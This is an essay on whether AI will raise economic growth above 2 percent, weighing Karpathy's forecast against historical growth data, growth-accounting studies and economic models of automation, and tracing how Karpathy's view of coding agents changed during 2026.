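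Roodman fitted the same idea to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his equation, the growth rate is *sy*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ*, where *y* is output and *s* and *δ* are constants. Random shocks such as epidemics also push output up or down. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is greater than zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger and the curve reaches infinity at some date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by nearly half. His middle estimate for the year output becomes infinite is 2047.

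Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman doesn't think it will. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population figures. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but by then population growth had been slowing for half a century. Roodman takes his own result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow much faster or collapse.

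He also points out that constant growth almost never occurs in a standard growth model where people, machines and technology all depend on output. Economists get constant growth by assuming that one of the three grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but its growth rate in the United States fell fourfold while growth in output per person hardly changed. So although the 2 percent growth rate is well established, its cause is not. It is reasonable to expect the rate to continue, but not to treat it as a law.

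Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided growth into separate stages, whereas Roodman fitted one curve. Hanson's 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* describes three "modes" of world output, each with a constant growth rate more than a hundred times that of the one before. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and it doubles every six years under industry once the slow changeover from farming is complete. That changeover explains why the world economy was doubling only every 15 years or so when he wrote. His curves missed the data by 1.7 percent on average, while the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10 percent.

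Hanson calculated that if the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, output will double every one to three weeks. But he had only a handful of past transitions to go on, and the same reasoning put the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper in 2000.

### Whether the old data can settle it

Whether past growth followed a smooth curve or a series of steps affects what we should expect next, but the data may not be good enough to tell which it was. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a single change around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a curve that had been accelerating for 10,000 years.

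An error in one population estimate can reverse the pattern. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. These suggest that growth sped up, from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year.

Christiano, whose four-year test for a slow takeoff came up earlier, accepted in a reply under Garfinkel's post that the figures for the year 1 could easily be that wrong. But he argued that once the bad data is removed, people should return to whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with. For him that was continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of steps. He also thought three separate exponentials were a poor fit for the figures since 1500, the most reliable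 ones.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but conceded that growth may well have sped up in episodes, because his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, made the output of 1820 look surprisingly high. He thought it quite possible that the last episode had already happened. He added that believing in episodes doesn't mean expecting steady growth, since Hanson believed in them and predicted the most extreme acceleration of all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

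Karpathy is therefore right to distrust the old records, and his doubts weaken the case for the smooth curves that people use to predict a singularity. But they do little to support his own forecast, because Garfinkel, the strongest critic of the data, was still confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Patel needed only that precedent for his argument.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

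Karpathy also claimed that nobody can find computers in GDP. The economist Matt Clancy made the same observation in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in which he and Besiroglu disagree about AI. He said that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world, but that someone looking for them in a chart of American growth would see almost nothing.

In 1987, the year he won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He meant labour productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. It had grown quickly after the Second World War and then slowed in the 1970s, just as companies were buying computers in large numbers. Economists called this puzzle the productivity paradox.

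Solow had also invented the usual way to investigate it, known as growth accounting. Economists measure how much more equipment workers have and how much more skilled they have become, and work out how much extra output this should produce. Whatever growth is left over they call total factor productivity (TFP), which covers better technology and better organisation along with any errors in the other measurements. Jones gives these figures for American private businesses:

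| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to TFP, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 2.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 2.2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7% | 1.1 |

Solow was right when he wrote, but productivity growth nearly doubled eight years later.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the example of electric motors to suggest why the gains from computers might be late. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Factory owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which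 saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This took time because old factories had to wear out and a generation of managers had to learn the new layout.

Karpathy's remark that the first iPhone had no App Store is a small version of David's argument, and David's history supports Karpathy on how slowly technologies spread. But it doesn't support the conclusion that their effects never become visible, because American manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations.

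Economists then tried to measure how much of the rise after 1995 came from computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, both at the Federal Reserve, credited information technology with about two-thirds of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth in the late 1990s. They counted both the extra computers, software and communications equipment that workers had and the rapid improvement in making computers and chips. In 2008, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh attributed 59 percent of productivity growth between 1995 and 2000 to information technology, and 38 percent between 2000 and 2006. Their figure for 1973 to 1995 was 43 percent. Computers were therefore contributing even when Solow could not see them in the productivity statistics, and growth in those years might have been slower without them.

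Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted at the time that the boom amounted to much. He attributed much of the speed-up to an ordinary economic upswing, and most of the rest to the small part of the economy that made computers and other durable goods. Productivity growth stayed high through the 2001 recession, which is evidence against the first explanation. Growth accounting cannot show what companies would have bought instead of computers. It also counts the gains from reorganising a warehouse or a chain of shops around computers as TFP, where nobody can tell them apart from other improvements.

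Karpathy found no sign of this because he looked at GDP. Output per hour grew about 1.2 percentage points faster a year from 1995 to 2007 than in the two decades before, but growth in GDP per person rose by only 0.3 points, from 1.82 to 2.13 percent a year. Before 1995, more people, especially women, were taking paid jobs, which kept income per person growing while productivity was weak. After 2000, the share of people in work fell. GDP also includes the government, whose productivity growth statisticians more or less assume to be zero.

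The boom was also short. Some economists date the slowdown in TFP to 2003, before the financial crisis, and from 2007 to 2013 output per hour grew at almost the same rate as in Solow's day. But the gains remained after growth slowed. Twelve years at the faster pace left output per hour about 15 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. If information technology accounted for two-thirds of that gain throughout, it made American workers about a tenth more productive.

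### The iPhone and free services

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, just before the recession, and productivity growth was weak for years afterwards. One possible reason is that GDP counts sales at market prices, which is a poor measure of what a phone does for its owner. When people stopped buying cameras, music players and GPS units because their phones did the same jobs, measured output fell even though people could do more than before. American GDP also leaves out the parts and assembly work that Apple buys abroad.

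Free services such as search engines and online maps are even harder to count, because the advertising that pays for them counts as a business cost rather than consumption. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without such services for a year. The median answers were about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps.

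These sums are large, but they do not show that growth was faster than measured. People would presumably ask for just as much to give up tap water or electric light, and GDP never counted the full value of those either. Long-run historical estimates have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* charts a world output series that leaves out the benefits of a wider variety of goods. Growth since 2004 is seriously understated only if the uncounted part has grown much faster than before.

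Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested and largely rejected the idea that productivity growth only seemed to slow after 2004 because GDP left out the value of free internet services. He calculated that the slowdown had reduced US output by some $3 trillion a year by the middle of the 2010s, far more than estimates of the uncounted value of internet services. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how heavily they used information technology. Free services probably made people better off than GDP suggests, but not by enough to amount to a second computer boom.

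Karpathy expects AI to repeat the history of computers, but that history doesn't quite support his forecast. After a delay of many years, computers raised productivity growth by about one percentage point for around a decade. If AI is just another computing technology, the most likely result is a similar rise, which would be clear in output per hour but could easily be missed in GDP.

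## Whether AI that replaces labour would raise the growth rate

Patel's main argument against the view that growth would stay at 2 percent was that true AGI would itself be a worker, the "actual replacement of a human in a server". He thinks the economy lacks labour more than anything else, and that any startup founder would say so. AI that could do a person's whole job would be like adding 10 billion people to the planet, all inventing things and starting companies.

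He also expected these workers to spread through the economy faster than earlier technologies did. He said nobody has to plan how a clever, experienced immigrant will fit in, because the immigrant works that out. Like Kremer, he thinks population growth drove most past economic growth. Population in the leading countries has since stagnated, and AI workers would in effect make it grow again.

Karpathy replied that computers and self-driving cars are labour too. He thought people who expect a boom were picturing "God in a box", whereas real AI would manage some tasks and fail at others.

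Patel and Karpathy were partly answering different questions, because Patel specified an AI that can do everything a worker does and Karpathy described one that can't. Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because it denied Patel's premise, which is a fair complaint about the logic. But AI that can do only some of the work comes first, and the forecast for the next few decades depends on how long that phase lasts.

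Patel's examples of Hong Kong and Shenzhen only partly support his argument. They show that an economy can adapt to such rapid growth, which counts against the view that slow diffusion always holds growth to a few percent. But both had many capable people and little capital, and they could buy machines and copy methods from richer places. Frontier economies have nobody to copy, so the examples do not show that they could grow as fast.

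### Labour, capital and ideas

Economists usually explain output by the number of workers, the stock of machines and buildings (capital), and the stock of ideas about how to use them. A common formula is *Y* = *K*<sup>0.4</sup>(*AL*)<sup>0.6</sup>, where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* ideas. The 0.6 is labour's share of income.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how Patel's 10 billion extra people would affect output. Added to a world of about 8 billion, they would multiply labour by 2.25 and, with the same machines, raise output by 63 percent. Once investors had built enough machines for everyone, output would also reach 2.25 times its old level, but output per worker would be back where it started. So a single addition of workers causes only a temporary burst of growth, and lasting growth in output per worker has to come from ideas.

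Jones (2024) contrasts ideas with machines in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A thousand workers need a thousand computers but can all share one invention, as in Kremer's theory.

Ideas also seem to get harder to find. A simple way to write this is

growth rate of *A* = *νR* / *A*<sup>*d*</sup>

where *R* is the effort put into research, *ν* is a constant and *d* measures how quickly finding new ideas gets harder as the stock grows. Korinek and colleagues set *d* at 2.86, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and others. To keep ideas growing at a steady rate, research then has to grow 2.86 times as fast as the stock of ideas.

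In their version of the American economy without AI, ideas grow by 1.67 percent a year, which requires research to grow by about 4.8 percent. GDP growth of 2 percent supplies less than half of that. The rest comes from raising research's share of GDP every year, from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. This explains how growth could stay steady while population growth slowed and ideas got harder to find. But the share cannot rise forever. If it stopped rising, growth in output per worker would eventually fall to about 0.2 percent a year under the same equations, because the labour force grows by only 0.33 percent.

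These figures support the best defence of Karpathy's forecast, which is that AI may only stop growth from slowing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, calls this scenario "business as usual" and considers it pessimistic but possible. The weakness is that AI would have to add only about as much growth as would otherwise be lost. Earlier technologies did roughly that, but a machine that does research could easily add more.

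### When growth feeds on itself

In the equation above, research grows slowly because it depends on people. If AI systems can do research, companies can use their output to buy more of it. New ideas then raise output, and higher output pays for more AI researchers, which find more ideas.

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on two numbers. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises output by *η* percent, including what the economy gains from buying more machines. If a fixed share of output goes to research, research also rises by *η* percent. Putting this into the equation gives

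growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>*η* − *d*</sup>

Growth speeds up as ideas accumulate if *η* is greater than *d*, and fades if it is smaller. The condition for an explosion is therefore

Φ = *η* / *d* > 1

In the no-AI economy just described, *η* is 1 and Φ is 0.35, so growth does not explode. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, a Φ of two-thirds gives 2 percent growth and a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 percent. Growth can stay at Karpathy's constant rate only if Φ stays near a particular value while machines take over more of the work, but automation tends to raise Φ.

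*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates Φ from American data. The estimate is 0.95 if AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, and 2.06 if machines everywhere start to improve as fast as computers have. In a simple version of the second case, starting from growth of 4.2 percent a year, output becomes infinite after 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 22.5 years. Infinite output is impossible, so this date only marks where the model stops making sense.

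The most extreme case is an economy in which machines can do every task. The number of people then no longer limits output, because the economy can build more machines to do the work. Output depends only on how many machines there are and how productive they are. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Those figures imply growth of 3 percent a year. At the same investment rate, growth would be 11 percent if the machines became twice as productive and 27 percent if they became four times as productive.

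Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few tasks it cannot do may be enough to prevent this. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy argued that AI might cause "explosive" growth, for which it set the threshold at 30 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found growth about ten times faster than today's plausible if AI can replace labour broadly. They cautioned against high confidence in this outcome because regulation and physical bottlenecks might hold it back.

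Patel asked about growth once AI can do everything, and none of these analyses predicts 2 percent growth in that case. His argument is stronger than Karpathy's there.

### Weak links

Karpathy's answer is much stronger if AI can do only some tasks. Charles Jones worked on the 2019 model, and he and Tonetti based the new one on the idea of weak links. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, leaked in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not prevent it. Similarly, if an economy needs all its tasks, the ones that don't improve limit output, however much the others improve.

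Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. At 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive is enough to make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

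(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by less than 1 percent at *σ* = 0.3, and by 2 percent at *σ* = 0.5.

Computing is the best historical example. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and what hypothesis to test. Information technology earns only a few percent of American income, because its price fell faster than its use grew. In a 2021 study of whether a singularity was approaching, the Yale economist William Nordhaus also focused on how easily information can replace other inputs. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

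Patel had noticed the same effect in wages. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but their numbers and pay have grown. Patel guessed that if machines do 99 percent of a job, the person who does the last 1 percent becomes very valuable, but that person's wage collapses once a machine can do that too. Karpathy thought radiology was a bad example because the job is messy and involves patients as well as scans. Jones uses radiology as a standard case of weak links and contrasts it with Uber driving, where a self-driving car does every task and wages fall.

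Weak links also help explain why Karpathy found no jump in GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across private business. By their count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

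This is good evidence for Karpathy's view that growth has long been a matter of gradual automation, but the measurement is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each sector's essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken them over at different dates, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as estimated, the advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

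Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its harms. Raising output requires improving nearly every link, whereas an attacker using AI to break into the financial system needs to damage only one.

### Karpathy's 10 to 20 percent

In the interview, Karpathy guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the economy is pure knowledge work, which someone could do from home. He used this figure to illustrate how much people concede when they leave physical work out of the definition of AGI. It can also be used to estimate how much growth the AGI he describes could cause.

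Suppose that 20 of every 100 workers do knowledge work and that the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does the knowledge work for free, those 20 can move into the other jobs, which then have 100 workers instead of 80. Output rises by at most 25 percent, and by that much only if the displaced workers can do the remaining jobs and those jobs have 25 percent more machines and buildings.

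The effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. Spread over 30 years, a 25 percent gain adds about 0.75 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good period. Over five years it adds 4.6 points a year, more than any technology has added to American growth.

Karpathy's guess looks low by his own criterion. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified American occupations and found that people could do 37 percent of jobs entirely from home. These jobs account for 46 percent of wages, or about 28 percent of the economy if labour earns about 60 percent of national income. Korinek and colleagues' wider category of cognitive occupations covers 62.4 percent of workers, but it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, so a computer alone could not do all of that work.

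| Share of labour's tasks that become free | One-off gain in output | Extra growth over 30 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, Karpathy's lower guess | 11% | 0.35 points a year | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 20%, his upper guess | 25% | 0.75 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 46%, wages of jobs people could do at home | 85% | 2.1 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| 62.4%, all cognitive occupations | 166% | 3.3 | 10.3 | 21.6 |

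If the share of knowledge work is 46 percent instead of 20, growth doubles even if the change takes 30 years. The forecast of steady 2 percent growth therefore holds only if the share is small and diffusion is slow.

Fixed proportions are also the strictest assumption. With *σ* at 0.3, a fifth of labour's tasks becoming free would eventually raise output by about 38 percent. Jones and Tonetti's own figure for cognitive work is less than 20 percent, even though they suppose that AI does half of labour's tasks, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. But they change nothing else, so the displaced workers in effect stay idle. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and used the existing machines, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. If investors then built machines for them until capital earned its usual return, output would reach about 2.7 times its old level.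 Retraining half the workforce and building all those machines would take a long time, so slow adjustment is better support for Karpathy's view than the weak links themselves.

### What the models project

The calculation above leaves out new ideas and assumes AI is free and everyone uses it. Projections for particular years need estimates of how many tasks AI can do, how much people use it for them, and how much cheaper it makes each one.

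Korinek and colleagues estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying how many of labour's tasks it can do, how much people use it for those tasks, and how much it saves. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can do 30 percent of labour's tasks, people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and it cuts the cost by about a third. Labour is 60 percent of the economy, so total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent because companies also invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of labour's tasks, people use it for 60 percent of that work, and it more than doubles productivity there. Compared with a path without AI, GDP is 32 percent higher, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower, and other workers, whose work now limits output, earn 34 percent more.

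Almost none of this growth comes from faster research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research gets a fixed share of a larger economy and ideas take decades to accumulate. New ideas in the model also do not make AI any better, and Korinek and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low for that reason. But their result shows that growth could reach 15 percent a year without the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, if AI takes over existing work quickly enough.

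Jones and Tonetti look further ahead and let new ideas speed up automation. They ran their model on the two cases for which they estimated Φ. If AI continues past patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than on a steady 2 percent path. If all machines improve like computers, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. By May, Jones's revised figures had growth in the second case reaching 13 percent by 2040, so the results are sensitive to the details. The second case starts in 2020 at about twice the growth rate the American economy has sustained since then, so any such break from the past would have to start later.

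Jones and Tonetti also report two estimates by other economists for the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, estimate 0.7 points.

| Analysis | Assumption about AI | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest savings on a limited set of tasks | Adds less than 0.1 points a year for ten years |
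| Aghion and Bunel | Same approach, different data choices | Adds 0.7 points a year for ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Does 4% of labour's work by 2030 | 2.4% a year in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Does 12% | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Does 30% | 15.4% in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | 2.5% by 2075 |
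| Jones and Tonetti, break with the past | All machines improve as computers have | Nearly 10% by 2040, explosion around 2060 |

Karpathy's forecast is close to those in three of the seven rows, so it is a respectable view among economists. Those rows assume either that AI will do little of the economy's work in the near future or that its progress will resemble earlier automation. The AGI that Karpathy expects within about ten years fits the other rows better.

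### How long people remain the weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and people at AI companies to weak links. Economists take these bottlenecks seriously and estimate small effects, while AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within decades or even years.

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, presents the economists' case that AI will not create more land or natural resources and that companies and governments will still take time to reorganise.

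Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the framework but changes the assumption about how long some work will need people. Jones's examples of work that may need people for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and teaching a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because he thinks general-purpose robots now need mainly more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. He argues that *σ* will not matter much once people are no longer the bottleneck, because machines can expand the remaining limits, such as energy. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

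His main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, but those tasks are done on a computer. He asserts that the trend will carry over to physical work, which isn't enough to support a prediction for 2030. He has still identified the most important assumption, because in Jones and Tonetti's simulations the explosion comes only when the last weak links are removed, and a robot that can do ordinary manual work would remove many of them at once.

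Karpathy doesn't expect people to remain weak links for ever either. He told Patel that machines would do more and more of the digital work and "eventually even the physical work some amount of time later". In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. If a few essential tasks always need people, growth first rises and then falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In both cases, weak links can keep growth near 2 percent for decades, but not permanently.

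## How Karpathy's view of agents changed from December 2025

How long people remain the weak links depends on how fast agents improve, and Karpathy changed his view of that within ten weeks of the interview. On 26 December 2025 he wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) ("Karpathy: only 5,000 people worldwide have seen what AI can really do") traces his year from that post. He compared the change in software development to a magnitude 9 earthquake, and the new tools to a machine that aliens had left without a manual. He thought a programmer who mastered them might become ten times as productive.

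In a post on 26 January, which *LLM Coding Notes* (2026) summarises, he said that in November he had written about 80 percent of his code himself, with autocomplete, and left 20 percent to agents. In December agents wrote 80 percent, and his edits and touch-ups made up the rest. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. He mainly valued being able to take on projects he would not have bothered with before, or did not know enough to attempt.

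The same post lists the errors that remained. Agents now rarely got the syntax wrong, but they made "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". They made assumptions on the user's behalf and built on them without checking. They didn't ask when instructions were unclear, point out contradictions or object to a bad plan. They would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and cut the code down at once when Karpathy complained. He advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on any code that mattered.

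He also predicted a "slopacolypse" for 2026, a flood of almost-right code, articles and posts across the internet. He expected a lot of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside real gains. In the GitHub study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, coding activity rose six times as much as product releases, which fits that prediction fairly well.

Karpathy made his strongest statement on 26 February, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the change had not come gradually "in the 'progress as usual' way". His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own, when three months earlier it would have taken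 him a weekend.

That post exaggerates the contrast. In October he had told Patel that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. He later told an audience at Sequoia, an investment firm, that he had also been on a break in December and had more time to try them. But other experienced programmers noticed a change at about the same time. Willison dates it to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder credits that model and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 with changing Karpathy's mind.

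### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run machine-learning experiments while the user sleeps. It is the most concrete evidence that he changed his mind, because the agent works on a cut-down version of nanochat, the program on which he had found agents "not net useful" five months earlier.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the results, and neither the agent nor the user changes it. The second contains the model and its training routine, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes in English. The agent edits the second file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip, and checks the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it was not trained on. If that number falls, the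 agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It did about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. He applied those changes together to a network twice as deep. They cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 percent, according to Blockchain News. He reported on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that a second round had brought it down to 1.65 hours.

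In a January post collected in Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, Karpathy estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. At that rate an 11 percent cut takes six or seven weeks, and the agent managed it in two days. But the comparison overstates the agent's achievement, because nanochat was a young program with many easy improvements left. Its training time had already fallen from 3.04 hours to 2.02 in the five weeks before the agent started.

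Critics on Hacker News thought autoresearch only reinvented hyperparameter tuning, the automatic search for good settings that engineers have used for years. One argued that standard methods would have found most of the agent's changes faster. Karpathy called this view "wrong and short-sighted", saying the agent learns from each experiment and can rewrite the code in any way. He conceded that without more specific instructions it tends to do something close to tuning. In the second round he told it to look for ideas in a related project, modded-nanogpt, and it successfully added two pieces of network design from there. So the agent could pick, adapt and test published ideas, but these rounds don't show it inventing any.

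Other commenters asked whether gains measured in five-minute runs would last. A change may help a model learn quickly at first but limit it later, so an agent that keeps every change with a short-term gain can get stuck. The success on the larger network partly addresses this concern, but that network was still tiny by commercial standards.

The method works outside AI too, wherever a program can score the result. Tobias Lütke, the head of the shopping software company Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53 percent faster on his benchmarks. Willison pointed out that this depended on the software's 974 existing tests, which showed at once when the agent had broken something.

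Karpathy thought the experiment had large implications for AI research. "All LLM frontier labs will do this," he wrote in a post quoted in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). He called it "the final boss battle" and said that doing it at a large scale would be more complex but "just engineering". Agents would tune small models together and pass the best ideas up to larger ones, and people would "(optionally)" contribute on the edges. In October he had cited the models' weakness at unfamiliar code as a reason for longer timelines, but in March he expected agents to do much of the research anyway.

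Kahn noted that autoresearch was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent improved a much smaller model, not itself. In the Hacker News thread, engineers gave the agent 16 chips and it reached the same result in an eighth of the time, so each chip did half as much useful work. This hints that Patel's million copies of Karpathy would speed up research, but with diminishing returns.

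### From Sequoia to Anthropic

Sequoia interviewed Karpathy on stage on 20 April (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026), and he posted a cleaned-up transcript ten days later (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). He called December 2025 "a stark transition". He had kept asking the newest models for larger pieces of code, the code kept coming out fine, and he could no longer remember when he had last corrected it.

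He also had an explanation for why programming came first. Language models automate what a person can verify, he said, whereas ordinary software automates what a person can specify. Reinforcement learning needs a clear reward, and code provides one because a test passes or fails. The laboratories must also choose to build the training exercises, which they do where there is money. By his account, this is why a model could restructure 100,000 lines of code but also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

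Karpathy had called reinforcement learning terrible in the interview with Patel, and at Sequoia he still described it as "bolted on top" of a model that has learned to imitate text. He expected it to leave abilities "jagged". But its part in the December change showed that he had been wrong about how far it could go in programming before anyone replaced it. Whether other work changes in the same way depends on how much of it people can turn into scored exercises. Karpathy thought "almost everything" could be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, by using a council of LLM judges, though six months earlier he had told Patel about an LLM judge that gave full marks to gibberish. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach takes the April argument to mean that verifiability mainly determines the order in which jobs are automated.

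Karpathy joined Anthropic in May. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he went to the pretraining team, whose huge training runs give Claude its general knowledge, to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up that research. This removes most of the difference Kahn had noted between autoresearch and self-improvement, because Claude now helps produce the next Claude, though people still run the process. In October 2025 Karpathy had preferred education to returning to a laboratory, partly because he feared a future in which people are comfortable and helpless. He now said that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative", and that he would go back to education "in time".

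His public statements since then call for more caution, because he works for a company that sells coding agents. In June he praised Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". He invoked Jevons' paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper, and said his own demand for software was growing.

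### Four groups of people

Karpathy first tried to explain why people disagreed so much about AI in April 2026, when he described two groups talking past each other. One group judged AI by free chatbots, such as an OpenAI voice mode that runs on a much older model, while the other paid for the best coding agents and watched them work alone for an hour. He tried again in October, this time dividing the world's eight billion people into four groups, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* ("Karpathy just warned that humanity's understanding of AI is splitting apart").

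| Group | His rough estimate | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Have hardly used a language model | 6 billion | 75% |
| Use free chatbots now and then | 1 to 2 billion | 20% |
| Use the best paid models intensively for technical work | 20 million | 0.2% |
| Have access to the laboratories' unreleased systems | 5,000 | 0.00006% |

Karpathy's figure of 5,000 people in the last row is about access, but headlines turned it into a claim that only 5,000 people understand AI. He said those people had seen thousands of agents work together for weeks on very large software projects, find security holes and do new mathematics, faster than people could check the results. A year earlier, he had told Patel that people would gradually lose their understanding of what automated systems do, and here he described that beginning to happen inside the laboratories.

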